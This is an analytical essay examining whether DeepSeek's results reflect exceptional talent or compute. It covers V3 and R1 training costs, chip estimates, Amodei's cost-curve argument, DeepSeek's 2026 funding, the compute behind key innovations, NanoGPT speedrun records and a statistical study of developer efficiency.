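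There is good reason to doubt the citation figures, because OpenAlex probably confused some DeepSeek authors with other people of the same name. It has to work out which papers belong to which person, and many Chinese researchers have the same name once it is written in Latin letters. The study's list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, the drug makers Pfizer and Amgen, and a cancer center in Texas, all unlikely places to find people who build language models. One of the main researchers behind DeepSeek's coding model appears as a former member of Pharmaron, a company that does research for drug makers. Liang himself appears as someone who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but by the usual account he studied at Zhejiang University and then built a trading business in China.

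Mistakes of this kind add foreign institutions and other people's citations to an author's record. The true share of staff with American experience is therefore probably below 24%, and the share trained entirely in China is probably above 55%, so the study's main finding holds up. The claim that the team was academically established is much weaker. The reported average of 61 publications per author is high for a group Liang described as recent graduates.

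DeepSeek's team was smaller than OpenAI's, but not dramatically so. Tao (2026), in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, puts the core team behind R1 at about 150 people. The V3 paper credits 197 people. Of these, 148 worked only in research and engineering, and most of the rest labelled data or handled business and legal matters. OpenAI credited 265 people on the o1 safety report.

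A handful of researchers may have been at the center of DeepSeek's work. The R1 paper names 18 of its 194 authors as core contributors, and four of those 18 had also been the only core contributors to DeepSeek's coding model. But we can't infer from these credits how much worse R1 would have been without those four.

The study also doesn't show that DeepSeek's people were better than those at other labs. Johnston and Zegart did not examine other Chinese companies that recruited from the same universities, and publication records can't show what the same team would have managed with fewer chips. Their main finding counts against the claim that such people are scarce. If a company can get close to the frontier mostly with recent graduates of Chinese universities, many more people could probably do this work.

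### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated its training cost by assuming that an H800 chip rents for $2 per hour and multiplying that price by the total chip-hours. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million for all 14.8 trillion. Extending the model to longer texts and training it to follow instructions added 124,000.

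DeepSeek published a separate cost figure for R1 only in September 2025, when the R1 paper appeared in the journal *Nature*. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, and R1's ran on the same number of chips for about 80 hours. Together with generating training examples, this took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
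|---|---|---|
| V3, main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, training to follow instructions | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1, generating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, reinforcement learning | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Anyone repeating the work from the beginning would have to pay for both V3 and R1, about $5.9 million. A company that already has a model as good as V3 would pay only the $294,000 for the second stage.

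The number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 is plausible, although some people suspected the company of making up its V3 figure. Training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which over 2.664 million chip-hours works out to 343 trillion operations per second per chip. An H800 can in theory do nearly 1,000 trillion per second with 16-bit numbers, and twice as many with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for most of the work. Running at about a third of the 16-bit maximum is ordinary for a large training run. This check relies on DeepSeek's word for the amount of training text, which outsiders can't verify, although they can verify the size of the model.

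The more serious problem is that the figure excludes the cost of earlier research and of all experiments on designs, algorithms and data. DeepSeek said so in the same paper, but most headlines left this out. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* adds that DeepSeek didn't rent the servers and carried out more than one training run.

Buying the hardware costs far more than renting it for two months. At roughly $20,000 per chip, a price implied by an estimate discussed below, the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would have cost about $41 million. The rental price is still a fair measure of what one run costs, since the chips can be used again. But it also leaves out salaries. Epoch AI puts the pay of DeepSeek's junior researchers at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and at that rate a team of 150 costs $15 million to $30 million a year.

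The figure also leaves out the cost of models used to make V3. The last stage of V3's training took 5,000 chip-hours, or less than two and a half hours on the company's cluster. It was so short partly because DeepSeek could use worked reasoning from a model in the R1 series, whose training is not counted in V3's cost. V3's main design ideas came from V2, and neither figure includes the cost of developing them.

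The $5.6 million figure is a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run if one already knew exactly what to do, but it is no use for estimating what DeepSeek spent to find that out.

### The reported 50,000 chips

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's hardware comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. In January 2025 it reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips and estimated that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, not counting operating costs. Amodei repeated the number of chips, though he said he could not be certain the report was true. He guessed that the chips had cost around $1 billion and that the largest American AI companies had only two or three times as many.

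The 50,000 figure is easy to misstate, and Amodei did so himself in interviews, where he spoke of 50,000 H100s, Nvidia's best-known Hopper chip. He corrected this in the essay. The reported stock was a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. The H20 is less suited to training, so 50,000 mixed chips are less useful to a lab than 50,000 H100s. US export controls had never allowed the H100 to be sold to China, so DeepSeek could have obtained any H100s only by smuggling, according to Amodei. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export rules.

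DeepSeek has confirmed much less. The V3 paper describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and a 2024 paper by High-Flyer's engineers describes a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, the generation before Hopper. Johnston and Zegart cite another estimate, that DeepSeek's true computing costs were closer to half a billion dollars. There is firm evidence that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had more than 10,000 advanced chips between them, but much weaker evidence that they had 50,000 Hoppers.

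DeepSeek's later accounts provide an indirect check. *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports revenue of about 475 million yuan and a net loss of about 715 million yuan for January to July 2026. That implies expenses of roughly 1.2 billion yuan, or $177 million, in seven months. Written off over five years, Amodei's $1 billion of chips would account for about $117 million of this, while SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion of servers would come to $187 million, more than the total. The accounts therefore fit Amodei's figure better, but they aren't conclusive, because High-Flyer may own the chips and DeepSeek may have bought others since.

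How much computing DeepSeek had left for other work depends heavily on which chip count is right. Running 50,000 chips for a year gives 438 million chip-hours, of which the published training of V3 and R1 would have used less than 1%. The rest would have been available for experiments, failed runs, smaller models and serving users. If DeepSeek had only the 2,048 H800s, the same training would have used 16% of a year's chip-hours.

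Liang said in the 2024 interview that his main constraint was the embargo on advanced chips and that money had never been the problem. Six months before DeepSeek became famous for its efficiency, he also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. He thought they needed twice as much because their models and training methods were less efficient, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data.

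Amodei disagrees about the constraint, arguing that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American companies and that export controls were not the main reason for its inventions. He probably goes too far on the second point. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around the H800's slow links, and they would have had less reason to do so with unrestricted chips. But V3's smaller cache and its mixture of experts would be useful on any hardware. The two men may also have been talking about different things, since a company can have enough chips for its current model and too few for the next one.

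### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

If training costs always fall quickly, a cheap new model need not be a sign of unusual talent. This is the core of Amodei's argument about V3, which he compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which his own company had trained earlier in 2024. He reasoned that the cost of reaching a given quality falls about fourfold a year, so by the end of 2024 a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a third or a quarter as much as Sonnet did. V3 was also somewhat worse than Sonnet, a gap he put at a factor of two in compute.

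If Sonnet cost $40 million, then after a year of normal progress an equally good model would cost $10 million, and a weaker one that needs only half as much compute would cost $5 million. An eightfold saving would therefore be normal, which is why Amodei called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

Amodei says the fourfold rate is a guess. The only measured rate he gives is 1.68-fold a year, from a 2020 paper by his team at OpenAI, and it covers algorithms but not hardware or engineering. *Algorithmic progress in language models* put the rate for language models at nearly threefold a year, with a wide margin of error. Cheaper chips and better use of them could bring that up to about four. Amodei also points out that Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price. But that is the price customers pay to use the model, which depends on competition and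 profit margins as well as costs, so it doesn't measure what the model cost to train.

He also applies the trend over too long a period. By his own account, V3 performed about as well as American models that were seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 in seven months and 3.2 in ten. With the twofold shortfall in quality included, the expected saving is between 4.5 and 6.3 times, not eight. It would be smaller still if costs fall more slowly than fourfold a year.

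| Fall in cost per year | Normal saving after 7 to 10 months | With a twofold shortfall in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | 1.4 to 1.5 times | 2.7 to 3.1 times |
| 3-fold | 1.9 to 2.5 times | 3.8 to 5.0 times |
| 4-fold | 2.2 to 3.2 times | 4.5 to 6.3 times |

The twofold shortfall is the least well-supported number. Amodei calls it generous to DeepSeek but does not derive it from any test. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall. It reports that V3 led the models without long reasoning in mathematics and competitive programming, but was slightly behind Sonnet in software engineering and behind both rivals in factual knowledge in English. Amodei replies that Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding, an advantage that exam-style tests may miss. On the curve of Kaplan and colleagues, halving the compute raises the loss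 by only about 3.5%, which is very hard to detect from a mixed set of scores. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the middle column of the table applies.

How much cheaper V3 was depends on what Sonnet cost, which Amodei gives only as "a few $10M's". V3 was 3.6 times cheaper if Sonnet cost $20 million, and nine times cheaper if it cost $50 million. With his fourfold rate and twofold shortfall, V3 is on trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million. DeepSeek beat the trend if Sonnet cost more than that, and fell short if it cost less.

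Amodei's conclusion is plausible, but it depends on a number that only his company knows. He also had reason to present V3 as unremarkable and chips as decisive, because he competes with DeepSeek and supports chip controls.

Comparing training compute rather than price, Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. If both figures are right, DeepSeek got close to o1's results with a tenth of the compute, a larger reduction than the trend explains, even with Amodei's allowance for lower quality. But the o1 figure is speculative, because OpenAI has not disclosed it and Epoch AI assumed that o1 was built on GPT-4o and that its reinforcement learning added little compute. If the true figure were half as large, the ratio would be five and R1 would be roughly on trend. Epoch AI also says that many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

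Another objection is that Amodei underrates R1. He considers it much less interesting than V3 and essentially a replication of o1, and he does not mention R1-Zero, the more original experiment. But he was right about the cost. He wrote in January 2025 that producing R1 from V3 was probably very cheap, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 came out eight months later. That figure also fits his explanation that several companies could suddenly build such models because the method was at an early, cheap stage, which he expected to be short.

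If V3 was exactly on trend, DeepSeek's people were about as productive as their counterparts elsewhere. Their talent could still have mattered, since costs fall partly because researchers and engineers at many companies find improvements, and Amodei himself calls DeepSeek's engineers very talented. V3 would therefore be a good example of what skilled staff contribute to AI in general, but not of a few exceptional people changing the pace.

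### Money and hiring in 2026

DeepSeek took no outside money for its first three years, and in 2024 Liang said he had no plans to raise any soon. In June 2026 the company closed a first round of about 50 billion yuan (over $7 billion). *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liang is putting in 20 billion yuan himself. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest outside investors.

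A second funding round followed in October. Its target rose from at least 10 billion yuan in July to about 100 billion, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites reports of a final sum of about 105.5 billion. The round valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan, or $91.7 billion.

According to Huxiu, Liang changed his mind for two reasons. Larger companies were hiring away some of his researchers, and DeepSeek struggled to compete because its share options had no market price. The company was also building its own data centers, which High-Flyer could hardly keep funding alone. The first funding round put a price on the shares, and DeepSeek set aside another 5% of them, worth about 17.5 billion yuan, for staff. Divided among 300 employees, that would be $8.7 million each, although some of it is presumably for future hires.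 Liang told investors that keeping the team stable was the one interest the company could not compromise on.

That is strong evidence that he considers his researchers hard to replace. Most of the money, though, seems to be going into compute. DeepSeek has not published a breakdown, but TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes plans for at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. At the September price of more than 250,000 yuan each, these would cost at least 40 billion yuan, or $6 billion. DoNews's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), citing the American publication The Information, reports that DeepSeek doubled the size of the second round partway through because the price of Nvidia's best chips was rising and because it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble.

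Money hasn't removed the constraint Liang described in 2024. Huxiu reports that Huawei could at first supply only about 16,000 of the 160,000 chips, while the big Chinese internet companies were getting well over 100,000. Liang reckoned that Huawei's chips were two years behind Nvidia's and that it took four of them to do the work of one. At that ratio, the whole planned cluster is equivalent to about 40,000 Nvidia chips, fewer than the 50,000 DeepSeek reportedly had at the time of R1. DeepSeek was also still looking for more Nvidia chips.

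The staff is growing too, and had passed 300 by the time V4 came out in April 2026. On 25 June DeepSeek announced that it wanted to "at least double the size of every department" (Hale, 2026, *Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI*). In *大扩军之后，DeepSeek怎么走* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the plan, Zimubang argues that the small team's real advantage had been organizational, because researchers could try an idea without waiting for managers to approve it. Zimubang contrasts DeepSeek with Google, which had some of the best researchers and plenty of compute but was late with AI systems for programming. If that is right, some of what people credit to DeepSeek's talent came from how the company worked, and DeepSeek may lose that advantage as it grows.

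In September DeepSeek advertised about 150 more positions, all in engineering. It wanted people with two to ten years of experience, rather than the recent graduates it had sought in 2024. Tao reported that Cui Tianyi, who leads one of its engineering teams, explained that everything in computing becomes far more complex at large scale, including data, machines, training runs and the simulated environments in which agents practice. The June drive had included jobs in algorithm research, so DeepSeek had not stopped hiring researchers, but by September its most pressing shortage seems to have been people who could keep very large systems running.

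## Who made the main inventions, and with how much compute

In 2017, eight people at Google developed the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, on a single machine with eight chips. By 2024, researchers were usually using more than a thousand times as much compute to test a new idea for training such models. The history of inventions supports the view that a few people can advance the field, but the support is stronger for 2017 than for today. We also can't tell from this history how long everyone else would have taken to find the same ideas.

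### Seven inventions

Most of the compute figures below come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which adds up the compute for the training runs reported in each invention's paper. The last column converts the figures into time on eight H100s running at a third of their maximum speed, about the fraction DeepSeek achieved on its chips.

| Invention | Authors and employer | Published experiments (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
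|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 8, Google | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 4 hours |
| Rotary position encoding (2021) | 6, Zhuiyi Technology | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 10 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 5, Stanford and the University at Buffalo | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 3 days |
| Chinchilla scaling rule (2022) | 22, DeepMind | 1.05 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | the V2 team, DeepSeek | 1.56 × 10²³ | 22 months |
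| Muon (2024) | Keller Jordan, Jeremy Bernstein and a few others, outside the large labs | no estimate | 25 minutes per run |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning, as in R1-Zero (2025) | 194, DeepSeek | no estimate | 17 months |

Small groups with little hardware invented the Transformer, rotary encoding, FlashAttention and Muon. According to a footnote in the Transformer paper, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed relying on attention instead of reading text one word after another, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer proposed using several attention heads. A student could afford to repeat these groups' experiments today. But most of the Transformer's value appeared only later, when OpenAI and Google trained far larger versions.

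Attention in the Transformer ignores word order by itself, so the model needs another way to represent each token's position. Su Jianlin and five colleagues at Zhuiyi, an AI company in Shenzhen, invented rotary encoding, which rotates each token's vectors by an angle that grows with its position, so that the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. They had about as much computing power as one H100. Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 both use rotary encoding.

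Tri Dao and Dan Fu, then doctoral students at Stanford, worked with three professors on FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention. Chips lose time moving a huge table of token comparisons in and out of slow memory, so FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to stay in fast memory. Because the result is mathematically the same, nobody had to train a large model to find out whether quality suffered.

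Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. A few directions usually dominate these adjustments. Muon makes the adjustments more equal across directions, so the model also learns in directions that would otherwise have little effect. Doing this exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication. Jordan (2024) says in *Modded-NanoGPT* that his group worked out many of the details on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, and took the multiplication method from a draft that Bernstein had sent them. He says that with Muon a model learns about 1.5 times as much per token and takes less than 2% more time.

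Finding scaling laws required a large lab almost by definition, because the laws describe what happens across a wide range of sizes. Kaplan and nine co-authors, mostly at OpenAI, found the first ones for language models, and the Chinchilla team corrected them. Barnett's figure for Chinchilla covers only the smaller experiments, because training Chinchilla itself took nearly six times that much compute.

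Latent attention is DeepSeek's method for shrinking a model's memory of earlier text. Liang said in his 2024 interview that one young researcher had the idea after studying how attention designs had changed, and that a team then spent several months getting it to work. DeepSeek compared it with ordinary attention in models of up to about 250 billion parameters. These tests would take eight H100s almost two years, but the cluster that trained V3 could run them in less than three days. Very few people anywhere could have tested the idea that thoroughly.

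OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to discover that reinforcement learning produces reasoning models. For R1-Zero, the table includes only the compute used for reinforcement learning. It excludes the training of V3, which DeepSeek needed as a starting point and which would take 38 years on eight chips.

Finding an idea seems to take little compute if the idea leaves the model's output unchanged or if its benefit shows in a small model. It takes a lot if the benefit appears only in large models or if the experiment needs a strong model to start from. Even an idea found with little compute usually needs work by a well-funded lab before anyone can rely on it. For example, the Chinese lab Moonshot had to adjust the Muon optimizer before it worked well in larger models, and then used it to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

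### Barnett's count of 36 innovations

Seven famous inventions are a small, hand-picked sample. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, took a more systematic approach. He went through the technical reports on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors and listed the 36 pretraining innovations that the developers had used. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

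Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible compute because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Among the others, compute per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while hardware speed grew 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments roughly doubled annually.

He then asked how many of these innovations would have been possible under a legal limit on compute. A limit equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half, and a limit of eight H100s would have done the same. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

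That is good evidence for small groups, but it overstates their chances. Barnett applies the two limits separately, and many techniques that stay within one exceed the other. One method of splitting a model across chips took hardly any operations to test, but its inventors used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. Only about 14 of the 36 innovations stay within both limits, and those tend to be old. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used at least 1,600 times as much compute as the Transformer. Barnett also counts a small refinement the same as the Transformer, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress.

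Five of the 36 innovations are DeepSeek's, and most of those took a lot of compute. The published experiments for all five add up to 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a sixth of V3's final training run, and four of the five innovations account for nearly all of that total.

However, researchers may have used more compute than they needed. The growth in compute may partly reflect labs that had more chips and saw no reason to use fewer. Under a strict limit, Barnett expects researchers to run smaller experiments, stop the bad ones earlier and look for different kinds of ideas. But his totals leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and any work that companies like OpenAI and Google keep secret. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and he thinks limits at that level might slow progress.

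### The contests to train GPT-2 quickly

Public speed contests show what individuals can do when compute is hardly a constraint. In the best known, the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight H100s to train a small language model until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. They may change almost anything except the text. The target is the loss that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached in May 2024 when he trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 in 45 minutes.

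| Date | Time | Contributors | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy and others | starting point |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Jordan and Bernstein | Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | Braden Koszarsky | faster attention over longer texts |
| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | six people | several small changes |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | three Yale students | adjustable attention and a shorter schedule |
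| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Herman Brunborg | hints from short word sequences |

The Yale students set their record as a class project, after dozens of failed experiments (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). By October the record was 39.9 seconds. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut it to 6.7 seconds by retrieving hints about short sequences of tokens. This was a bigger proportional gain than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. The method may help much less in a large model, which has already learned most common sequences.

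METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, classified the contest's 77 records up to March 2026 by how original their ideas were. By then, training was 31 times as fast as at the start. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made it 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work added a further factor of 3, and new inventions added a factor of only 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Much of the early skill lay in knowing the literature and getting other people's ideas to work together.

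In a second study, METR (2026) estimated that the NanoGPT speedrun had taken a total of about 1,650 hours of work up to April 2026, less than one person's working year, though this leaves out the research that contestants borrowed. Two leading contributors had each used about $3,000 to $4,000 worth of computing time. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Another contributor wrote in the discussion of *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* that most of that improvement was their own work and that the ideas were "pretty surface level". They said they had studied language models for only six months, in their free time.

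This is strong evidence that able individuals can find real improvements without a rich employer. But ideas were the bottleneck because a three-minute run on eight H100s costs only about a dollar. A contestant can test thirty ideas over a Christmas holiday, as one did, and discard 29 of them. That isn't practical with training runs like V3's, which cost $5 million each.

It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to large models. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the full-size GPT-2 on a common-sense test for $233, compared with Karpathy's $576. This reduced the cost by a factor of about 2.5, whereas on the small model the same version was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline. Jordan agrees that some of the contest's methods are unlikely to scale.

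Large amounts of compute have so far been a poor substitute for new ideas in these contests. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents spent two weeks on a version that lets contestants change little besides the optimizer. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, the agents had cut the number of training steps from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. The human record later reached 2,600. In a further round with newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest, but Prime Intellect found that no agent had produced a fundamentally new method.

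### What the 700-fold figure mixes together

People often sum up this progress by saying that the time needed to train a GPT-2-level model fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure as a simple measure of algorithmic efficiency. The economist Parker Whitfill estimated the fall in training time on fixed hardware, so the figure excludes the effect of better chips, but it still combines several kinds of improvement.

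Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives a rough idea of their sizes. Better methods cut the number of operations about 30-fold with the training text and model size held fixed. Better text and better use of it cut the number perhaps another 10-fold for the smallest GPT-2. OpenAI had apparently trained on the same text many times, which wastes compute. Faster software got a little over twice as much work out of each chip. These factors multiply to roughly 700, but the agreement is partly luck, because Gundlach's estimates for text and software are very uncertain and refer to different sizes of GPT-2.

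The number is smaller for the full-size GPT-2. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), calculated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training it in 2019 and that he could beat its score on a set of 22 tests for $73 in January 2026. The cost fell 600-fold, but chips had become about ten times cheaper per operation, so methods, text and software account for only about a 60-fold gain. His run took 3.04 hours and was the first entry by a new model on nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard*, a second contest that he started. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* reports a later time of 1.65 hours, which would raise the 60-fold gain to about 100-fold.

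A single clever entry can also change the 700-fold figure greatly. The small-model record was about 86 seconds in March 2026. Extending the calculation to Brunborg's 6.7 seconds would raise the figure to about 9,000, but that would not mean that training a frontier model had become 13 times cheaper since March.

### Why authorship doesn't prove necessity

Separate groups often find the same thing, which is the best reason to doubt that progress would have stopped without particular inventors. On the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot presented a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5. Its researchers had arrived at much the same training method, and both companies compared the model's answers with one another instead of training a value model. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.8% for R1. Without DeepSeek, there would still have been a comparable reasoning model that day, although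 Moonshot did not let others download its model as DeepSeek did.

FlashAttention also closely resembled earlier work. Five and a half months before it appeared, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google published a way to compute attention without storing the whole table. They aimed to save memory, and Dao's group later made attention much faster. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, and argued that most inventions become almost inevitable once the groundwork exists.

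R1 and Kimi k1.5 are weaker evidence than they seem that reasoning models were inevitable, because both teams were following o1. Nobody knows how long the field would have taken to develop reasoning models without OpenAI. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which both had a lot of compute, produced modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Their researchers may have been better, or they may have had the compute to test more ideas.

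Author lists also don't show how much each person contributed. The researcher who thought of latent attention is one name among many on the DeepSeek-V2 paper, so counting names will overrate some people and miss others.

Both sources also have survivorship bias. Barnett's list contains only ideas that ended up in successful models, and the speedrun table contains only records, so people who worked just as hard on ideas that failed don't appear. Suppose 1,000 equally able researchers each try five projects, and every project has a one in ten chance of becoming a major success. About nine of the researchers would have three or more successes through luck alone, and labs would see them as exceptional talents and pay them accordingly.

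### How unevenly scientists produce

Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because output in science is very uneven. Alfred Lotka measured this in 1926 by counting the papers of 6,891 chemists. About 58% had written only one. The number of chemists with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², so for every 100 with one paper there were about 25 with two and one with ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, Lotka's law implies that the 6% of authors with at least ten papers write about 45% of the total.

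Modern figures are similar. John Ioannidis and colleagues reported in 2014 that fewer than 1% of the 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011 had published every year. These scientists wrote or co-wrote 42% of all papers and 87% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations.

Smaller differences in ability can produce such gaps. The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that finishing a good paper depends on several skills whose effects multiply, such as picking a problem, working on it and knowing when to stop. Someone who is 50% better at each of eight such skills would produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much.

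Contributions to AI research look uneven too. In Barnett's list, Shazeer co-wrote the Transformer paper and was the only author of the paper on SwiGLU, a widely used change to the feed-forward network. Rico Sennrich, an academic, helped invent two of the listed techniques with very little compute. Mohammad Shoeybi, Jared Casper and Bryan Catanzaro, all at Nvidia, each co-wrote three papers. Those papers are about training on many chips and used hardware equivalent to between 64 and 480 H100s, so few others could have written them, however talented they were.

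In the speedrun, 10 of the 38 contributors accounted for 90% of the speedup. Jordan's name is on all nine records that cut the time from 45 minutes to 7.8, which is half of the progress up to March 2026 on a logarithmic scale. But he started the contest, when many known improvements had not yet been tried. The two contributors whom METR interviewed set 30% of the records but produced 12% of the speedup, because they arrived later. One of them had also spent about 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas, so part of the difference in results comes from how much time people spent.

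If Lotka's law holds inside AI labs, about six people in a research staff of 100 would produce nearly half of the results. Headcount would be a poor guide to a lab's strength, and a small lab with a few of the right people could invent more than a much larger one. A rival could also do great damage by hiring those six. The damage would last if they had been so productive because of their skill, but if the main reason was that the lab had given them the most chips and the most promising projects, their successors would soon produce nearly as much.

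## Statistical comparisons of hundreds of models

If skill matters more than compute, labs with better researchers should get higher scores than other labs from the same amount of compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested this on 809 models. It found that compute accounts for most of the performance of the best models, while efficiency matters much more among weaker ones. It also estimated that DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer, compared with 60.5 times for Microsoft. The first finding is probably right in direction but overstated. The DeepSeek figure is unreliable, partly because the study seems to have greatly overcounted the compute used for V3.

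### How to separate compute from everything else

The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and most of the data come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For each model, Mertens and colleagues recorded the developer, the release date, the score on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam) and the training compute, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. They then fitted this equation:

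Yᵢ = β₀ + β log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

Yᵢ is the score of model i, expressed as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. This scale allows for the fact that the last few points before 100% are the hardest to gain. The other terms divide the score into parts:

- β₀ is a constant, and cᵢ is the model's training compute.
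- δₜ is the same for all models released in one of three periods, so it represents what the whole field had learned by then.
- νⱼ is the same for all models from developer j. This is the "secret sauce".
- εᵢ is whatever remains, which is specific to the individual model.

The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds that much to the log-odds and raises a model at 50% to 69%. Dividing any other term by β and raising 10 to the result converts that term into a compute multiplier. DeepSeek's developer effect of 0.282 is therefore equivalent to 10^(0.282/0.789), or about 2.3, times the compute.

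The 809 models provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. About 770 of them are versions of 211 base models, and each version usually has the same compute figure as its base. Many comparisons are therefore between different ways of finishing the same base model.

### Compute at the frontier

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for only 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% is specific to individual models. The developer accounts for 14% or more, depending on which models are included. Compute accounts for more of the best models' performance because they have so much more of it than the rest. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the top model's performance to compute in their first period and 88% in their last.

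They also broke down the rise in the top score, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They did the same for the fall in the compute that a major developer needed to score at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score, adjusted for guessing | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | up 5,000-fold | down 50-fold |
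| Effect of compute on log-odds | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Among the top models, increased compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. Shared progress between the first period and the last had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5, which is substantial but far less than the 5,000-fold increase in compute itself. Among small models, shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally and together made up for a decrease in compute.

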